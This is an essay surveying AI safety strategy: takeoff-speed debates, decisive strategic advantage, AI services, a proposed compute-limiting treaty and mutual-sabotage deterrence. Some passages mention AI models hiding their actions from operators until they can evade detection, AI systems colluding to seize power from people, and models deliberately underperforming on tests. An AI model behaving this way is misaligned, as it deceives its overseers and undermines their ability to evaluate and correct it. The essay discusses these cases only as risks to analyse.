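Another of Yudkowsky's examples raises a more serious problem for learning from weaker systems. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave well, because it expects to be caught, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. The operators might therefore see good behaviour until shortly before a catastrophe, and their years of experience would have misled them. Yudkowsky also doubts that governments would act on a clear warning, and points to how slowly they expanded vaccine production during Covid.

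He expects world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that output might give little warning even if AI improved steadily, because AI could be a small part of the economy until late in the process. Suppose AI accounts for 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output rises by 18% in the first year and more than doubles in the second. Christiano's test would count this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed. The test is a better measure of AI's effect on the economy than of how much time people will have to make AI safe.

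### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI might improve AI very quickly, but in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he disputed that this requires an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Developers can automate these one at a time, and no single system needs to be good at all of them. Each product remains a stable system built for a particular job, but the improved tools speed up the next round of research, so Good's feedback loop runs through the whole research process rather than inside one machine.

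One of Drexler's examples is a translation service, which could draw on more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has, but whose job is only to turn one text into another. Acquiring resources or protecting itself would not help it do that job. The accident in Dewey's 2014 slides depended on goals like these. Drexler argues that they arise from open-ended goals about the distant future and would only hinder a service with a bounded task.

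If AI arrives as services, most AI projects would carry little existential risk, but Drexler thinks some danger would remain. Advanced services would include building new AI, so people could use them to build the self-modifying agents that worried Dewey. Drexler thinks someone probably will, unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

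Cheap services could therefore lower the average project's risk and still raise the total risk. Ten projects with a 2% risk each have about an 18% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If services let a thousand groups try, each with a fiftieth of that risk (0.04%), the chance is about 33%. Dewey's concern about projects that will not invest in safety is at least as serious in this scenario as in the fast takeoff he considers.

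A single project could still pull ahead. Drexler allows that automated research might open a wide gap between the first and second competitors, especially if the leader keeps its tools to itself, and that the leader could gain a decisive advantage. But he objects to treating such an advantage as a property of superintelligence, because a system that could overpower the world of 2019 might be unremarkable if its rivals had equally good systems. He leaves open how long governments would have to react. He expects weaker systems to provide plenty of experience with failures, but warns that extreme risks could arise sooner than people expect.

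The largest change concerns sovereign AI, which Drexler considers unnecessary and a poor solution. He doubts that anyone could define human values in a way that most people would accept, or build a system they would trust to optimise the world. He shares the worry that powerful states would try to stop it first. He proposes security services instead. Teams of AI systems would compete to design attacks and defences, and people would put ample defences in place before hostile agents existed. Surveillance would then show what untrusted groups could physically do, and the defences would block any threat, so people could live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values.

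Drexler's plan is itself a way to end the risk period. The people carrying it out would have to watch dangerous groups everywhere and be able to stop them, which is much of what Dewey's strategies require. They would also have to finish their preparations before anyone seriously opposed them. Drexler calls the proposal an abstract sketch and leaves open how powerful states would come to agree on it. If it works, the world doesn't need a sovereign AI, but it still needs protection that covers every project.

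### Can one project still pull ahead?

The sovereign and AI-empowered strategies both depend on a large lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain such a lead even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project in such a future would gain the ability to take over the world.

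Kokotajlo argued from the history of industrial technology, which changed so fast that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough, and technology projects often have leads of that length. The leading AI project could keep its discoveries secret for a few years while using everyone else's published ones, so it would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

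Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. Suppose a rival gains 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 ideas that the rival lacks, so the leader is three years ahead. Then public discoveries speed everyone up, and the rival gains 300 ideas a year. Even if the leader has doubled its hoard to 180 ideas by then, the rival needs only about seven months to gain that many. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 900.

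The tenfold speed-up also cuts the lead needed for conquest, from 30 years to three on Kokotajlo's assumptions. The leader began with a tenth of the lead it needed and now has a fifth, but only because it doubled its hoard. The speed-up alone brought it no closer, because it shortened the leader's own lead by the same factor. In his original argument, Kokotajlo applied the speed-up only to the lead a project needs and not to the lead it has.

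The outcome depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart, even as the distance between them grows. The leader's lead in years would stay the same while the lead needed for conquest shrinks, so his original conclusion could still hold. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, most of its lead in time disappears. He guessed that a corporation with 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for conquest.

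A slow takeoff makes Dewey's AI-empowered project harder, particularly for a private group, but does not rule it out. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, though Christiano doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might use AI-strengthened lobbying and activism to take over its own government.

A slow takeoff could end in disaster even if no project gets far ahead. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo had turned his attention from decisive advantages to points of no return that AI might cause. He thought the most plausible disaster might be a version of Christiano's "correlated automation failure", and Kokotajlo explained that he meant powerful AI systems joining together to take power from people. This could happen without any sudden jump in ability, and even at the most careful laboratories if their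 training methods had the same flaws as everyone else's. If a project used its AI to police careless rivals, that AI might then join the rivals' AI instead.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from people's slow adoption of those products. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of all working hours.

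Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to keep control of AI. If they are right, Dewey's risk period never begins, governments have decades to react, and nobody needs a sovereign AI or a decisive advantage. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

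Yudkowsky also expects regulation and reluctance to hold back the economic effects of weaker AI, until some system is capable enough to get around them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption does not settle their dispute with him. They disagree with him mainly about whether an AI could do enormous harm before anyone chose to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks mostly in deployment, whereas the accident Dewey feared could begin in a laboratory. They also decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, which limits what their essay can show about a danger that might build up over a century.

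The warning about drastic measures applies more to some of the four strategies than to others, because some would be harder to reverse. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, governments could close an inspection agency or repeal a ban, but they might have no way to remove a sovereign AI or a state that had used AI to dominate the world.

### The evidence in 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so Christiano's test remains undecided. Most of the recent evidence concerns an earlier stage, the use of AI in AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of using AI this way. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence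 because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR has since published its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so the company's account is no longer the only one. For Dewey's argument, it matters whether such acceleration leads to further acceleration. A single doubling of the pace would fit six years of progress into three, which would already leave governments less time. A fast takeoff, though, would require the pace to keep rising as AI took over more of the work.

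That could be difficult if some parts of research are much harder to speed up than others. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in 2026 that researchers could produce much more code without their research speeding up by as much, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous, their work goes at most twice as fast until AI speeds up the other half too.

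Even a limited speed-up could help one project pull ahead. A company that doubled its pace while an equal rival did not would gain about a year's lead each year. Kokotajlo's argument depends on such a lead, built on work the leader does not share.

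## What did later strategists make of the four strategies?

There is little direct evidence that Dewey's paper shaped later strategy. A few people discussed or cited it, and Turchin and his colleagues built on its list of strategies. Many later plans resemble one of the four strategies, but their authors could have come up with them without reading Dewey, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already made sovereigns, decisive advantages and international coordination familiar.

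### The exchange of June 2015

After Soares said he mostly agreed with the paper, the questioner asked which strategy his institute preferred, and guessed that it was a sovereign AI with the right goals. Answering someone else in the same session, Soares said he could see only two ways to succeed. In the first, someone builds an AI that shares its makers' aims and is powerful enough to safely stop other systems from starting an intelligence explosion. The second requires a very large amount of global coordination, so that humanity can either proceed slowly or go straight to whole brain emulation before anyone builds an AI modelled on the brain. He thought both looked hard and found the first slightly more promising, though he strongly supported any attempt to make the second more feasible.

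These two paths cover most of Dewey's list but divide it differently. An AI that stops the others could fit either of two strategies on that list, as a sovereign or as the tool of a human group. Emulation could give one group a decisive advantage in Dewey's scheme, but in Soares's it requires worldwide restraint. Like Bostrom, Soares expected that emulation research might lead to brain-like AI first.

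Dewey then joined the discussion, saying he wanted to keep options open, including strategies nobody had thought of yet. He had no strong favourite because all the strategies looked really hard to achieve. He believed this was roughly the median view at his institute. He also thought that most work then under way, including that of Soares's institute, helped with the first three strategies.

But work on one strategy can make another harder. Soares accepted that his institute's research might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. He defended it by arguing that the default path led almost entirely to disaster, so the research would mostly make disasters happen sooner, and it would create some successes. He preferred ten years that ended with AI built on solid foundations to twenty made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". If the default chance of success were one half, though,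 losing ten years could easily turn successes into disasters, and diplomats would have ten fewer years to negotiate.

### Sorting solutions by the number of AIs

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an early version of the 2019 paper on global solutions, Turchin and Denkenberger credit Dewey with exploring the problem of "other AIs" and list his four types of strategy. They then replace his scheme with their own, which sorts solutions by how many superintelligent AIs the world ends up with (none, one or many) and adds a category in which people become part of the AI.

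Dewey's sovereign AI and AI-empowered project both fall under "one AI". His international coordination strategy falls into two categories, because a ban would leave no AI and a joint project would leave one. His remaining strategy, a decisive advantage from another technology, becomes a means to another solution, since Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a country with overwhelming non-AI weapons might create the world government that an AI Nanny would need.

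The "many AIs" class includes an idea missing from Dewey's list, a network of AIs that would watch its own members and stop any that tried to grow without limit. The network would be safe only as long as it was more intelligent than any rogue AI. Its members would have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide everyone's future. Turchin and Denkenberger consider publishing research openly and increasing the number of AI teams to keep any single AI from getting too far ahead. By Dewey's reasoning, adding teams is dangerous because each one could cause a fast takeoff before the network is strong enough to stop it.

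In the last class, people might join themselves to AI through brain implants, or someone might build an AI around an emulated human mind. Nobody would have to give a separate machine the right goals, but the outcome would depend heavily on whose mind it was. By the published version, Turchin and colleagues favoured solutions, including Drexler's AI services and research on emulated minds, that could lead to an "AI police" made of many limited systems. They had moved some way from the single winner in Dewey's second and third strategies.

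Few other works appear to cite the chapter. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) includes it among 86 documents selected from an initial 1,781. The taxonomy covers 13 categories and 50 sources of risk, and Uuk and colleagues deliberately do not judge how plausible any of them are. The listing shows that the chapter is part of the academic literature, but not that anyone adopted its strategies. Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks usually build up gradually, as climate change does, unlike the risk from a fast takeoff.

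### Dewey's change of emphasis

By 2017 Dewey ran grants on advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about that work, Dewey (2017) framed the problem around "transformative AI" instead of fast takeoff. He meant AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution, and he put the chance of it by 2036 at more than 10%. He separated misalignment risks, which come from the control problem, from strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies respond to the prospect of such AI. They might race, fight pre-emptively or use it against most people's interests.

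Dewey planned to build two fields of experts, one for each kind of risk. Nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future and keep the best result, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal. He was fairly confident about how to expand technical research, since universities already had people with the right skills, but was unsure where to find strategists. He wanted them in place early so that nobody would have to make up a strategy in a last-minute panic.

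When an audience member asked whether AI could be slowed down, Dewey answered that he did not see good ways to do it, and that it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. He added that a lot of safety research needs fairly capable AI to work on. Both points count against an early ban, the simplest form of international coordination, which might delay the research it was meant to allow time for. But Dewey was talking about what a philanthropic funder could do in 2017, and governments have means of slowing AI that a funder lacks.

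### Later plans and where the fit breaks

By 2024, most work on AI governance leaned towards one of three plans. Supporters of a global moratorium, such as the campaign group PauseAI, wanted governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Supporters of strategic advantage, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wanted the United States and its allies to build controllable AI first and use their lead to limit the danger. Supporters of cooperative development, such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted many developers to build defensive technology before dangerous AI spread.

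A moratorium is a form of Dewey's international coordination, and strategic advantage is close to his AI-empowered project. Cooperative development fits none of his classes. Its supporters expect dangerous capabilities to reach careless groups eventually, and try to give careful developers as much time as possible to prepare. For Dewey, a delay is not enough unless defences become good enough to stop a careless project from causing an existential catastrophe, and stay that good as AI improves. Better software security and faster vaccines might achieve this against computer attacks and engineered viruses. They are much less likely to work against a fast takeoff, because the attacker could soon be more capable than everything defending against it.

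The choice among these plans depends heavily on how hard the control problem is and how much time remains. If the problem is easy and decades remain, ordinary regulation and cooperation may be enough. If nobody can solve it in time, only a halt helps, because it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first. Strategic advantage is most attractive when control is possible but time is short. It is also the hardest plan to abandon, because a country cannot easily call off a race once rivals have joined. Dewey's advice to keep options open therefore favours starting with cooperation, provided there is time to change course later.

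The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation, has changed its preferred strategy a great deal. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, it planned in the 2000s to build the first safe superintelligence itself. In 2015 Soares still leaned slightly towards a protective AI. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, current as of April 2026, considers four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds only one acceptable. In that one, countries build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop AI development everywhere) and then probably use it to halt development for a long time.

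The other three are a US national project to reach superintelligence first, a light-touch approach that leaves most decisions to companies, and a world in which countries sabotage one another's projects or threaten to. The national project is the closest to Dewey's third strategy. MIRI objects that the government could not reliably measure its lead, because models may deliberately do badly on tests. A more basic objection is that a country that won the race without solving the control problem would have no lasting advantage, since the AI would end up with the power. This objection would not apply to a project that had solved the problem first, so MIRI's verdict depends on its belief that developers are nowhere near a solution.

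The table approximately matches Dewey's classes with the later schemes. The last row lists later ideas that fit none of his classes.

| Dewey's class | Turchin and Denkenberger | Plans current in 2024 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International coordination | No AI, or one AI built jointly | Global moratorium | Off switch and halt |
| Sovereign AI | One AI | A possible result of strategic advantage | No match |
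| AI-empowered project | One AI | Strategic advantage | US national project |
| Other decisive advantage | A possible route to world government | No match | No match |
| No match | Many AIs, or humans within AI | Cooperative development | Light touch, threat of sabotage |

Neither of the more recent schemes lists sovereign AI separately, though the questioner in 2015 thought it was the end goal at both MIRI and Dewey's institute. Its supporters would have needed to solve nearly all of the control problem, and MIRI's researchers have become more pessimistic about doing so.

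### What a halt would involve

MIRI's researchers have also drafted the treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the computing power used to train AI and the research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover every country, as Dewey's argument also requires.

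The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

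The limit on chips matters because it would make it hard for a small secret group to pass the upper limit on training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, though they could reach the lower limit of 10²² in about a week. This protection weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after five years a run at the upper limit would produce a system that takes 32 times as much computing power to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, drawing on countries' experience of restricting work on nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect new ideas than to count chips.

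Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They expect the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

### Does deterrence end the danger?

The later scheme least like Dewey's four strategies came in 2025 from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Each state knows this and so holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the great powers were already in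 this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

One of the main objections to an AI-empowered project is that rivals may attack it. Deterrence uses that same threat of attack as protection. It also needs less trust than a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, rather than pushing them to speed up as a race does.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, D the damage from a nuclear war and I the cost of acting. The strike breaks even when the value of victory, V, satisfies

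πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D = 100 and I = 1, victory has to be worth 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, but 910 if it has a one in ten chance. Forces that can survive an attack make π small, so both sides wait, and they can do so safely. Waiting is dangerous in a race to superintelligence, because if the leader succeeds, the other side has nothing to retaliate with, and if the leader loses control of its AI, both sides suffer the catastrophe.

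This is a decisive objection to a threat to retaliate after a project has finished. MAIM relies on stopping the project before then, so it can escape the objection if states notice a dangerous project in time and can disable it. Both conditions could fail. A fast takeoff might leave only weeks between the first visible sign and the point where sabotage no longer works. And as states protect their projects better, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave missiles as the only threat, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several of the scheme's critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

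Even if deterrence works, it only manages the risk period. It targets states that seek dominance, but Dewey also worried about projects that are merely careless. MIRI notes that countries might keep building advanced AI for economic reasons, and that some of it could be capable enough to escape control. Deterrence also has to succeed every year, and like a treaty, it may eventually fail.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that it was never meant to be permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, interprets its aim as avoiding superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Deterrence could then lead into one of Dewey's strategies, most plausibly international coordination, because states that threaten each other's data centres have a reason to agree on what counts as a threat and to let inspectors in. MIRI compares such agreements to the START treaties on nuclear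 weapons and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets. The naval treaty is a mixed precedent, since Japan renounced it in 1934 and a new arms race followed.

### From surviving governments to relying on them

Dewey required that a strategy still work if governments became involved, but most of the later plans depend on them. Only governments can enforce a halt or make a credible threat to bomb a data centre, and the strategic-advantage plan puts the leading laboratories under full or nearly full state control.

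Governments have become involved more slowly than these plans assume. MIRI described the world of April 2026 as close to its light-touch scenario, with companies still making most of the key decisions. It expected governments to do more as AI became important to armies and economies, such as by demanding to know what companies were building and protecting models from foreign spies.

Such steps do not commit a government to any one strategy. A state that tracks advanced chips to keep them from a rival also gains some of the tools it would need to verify a halt. Tighter secrecy around its laboratories, however, protects a national lead but makes it harder for other countries to check that the work has stopped.
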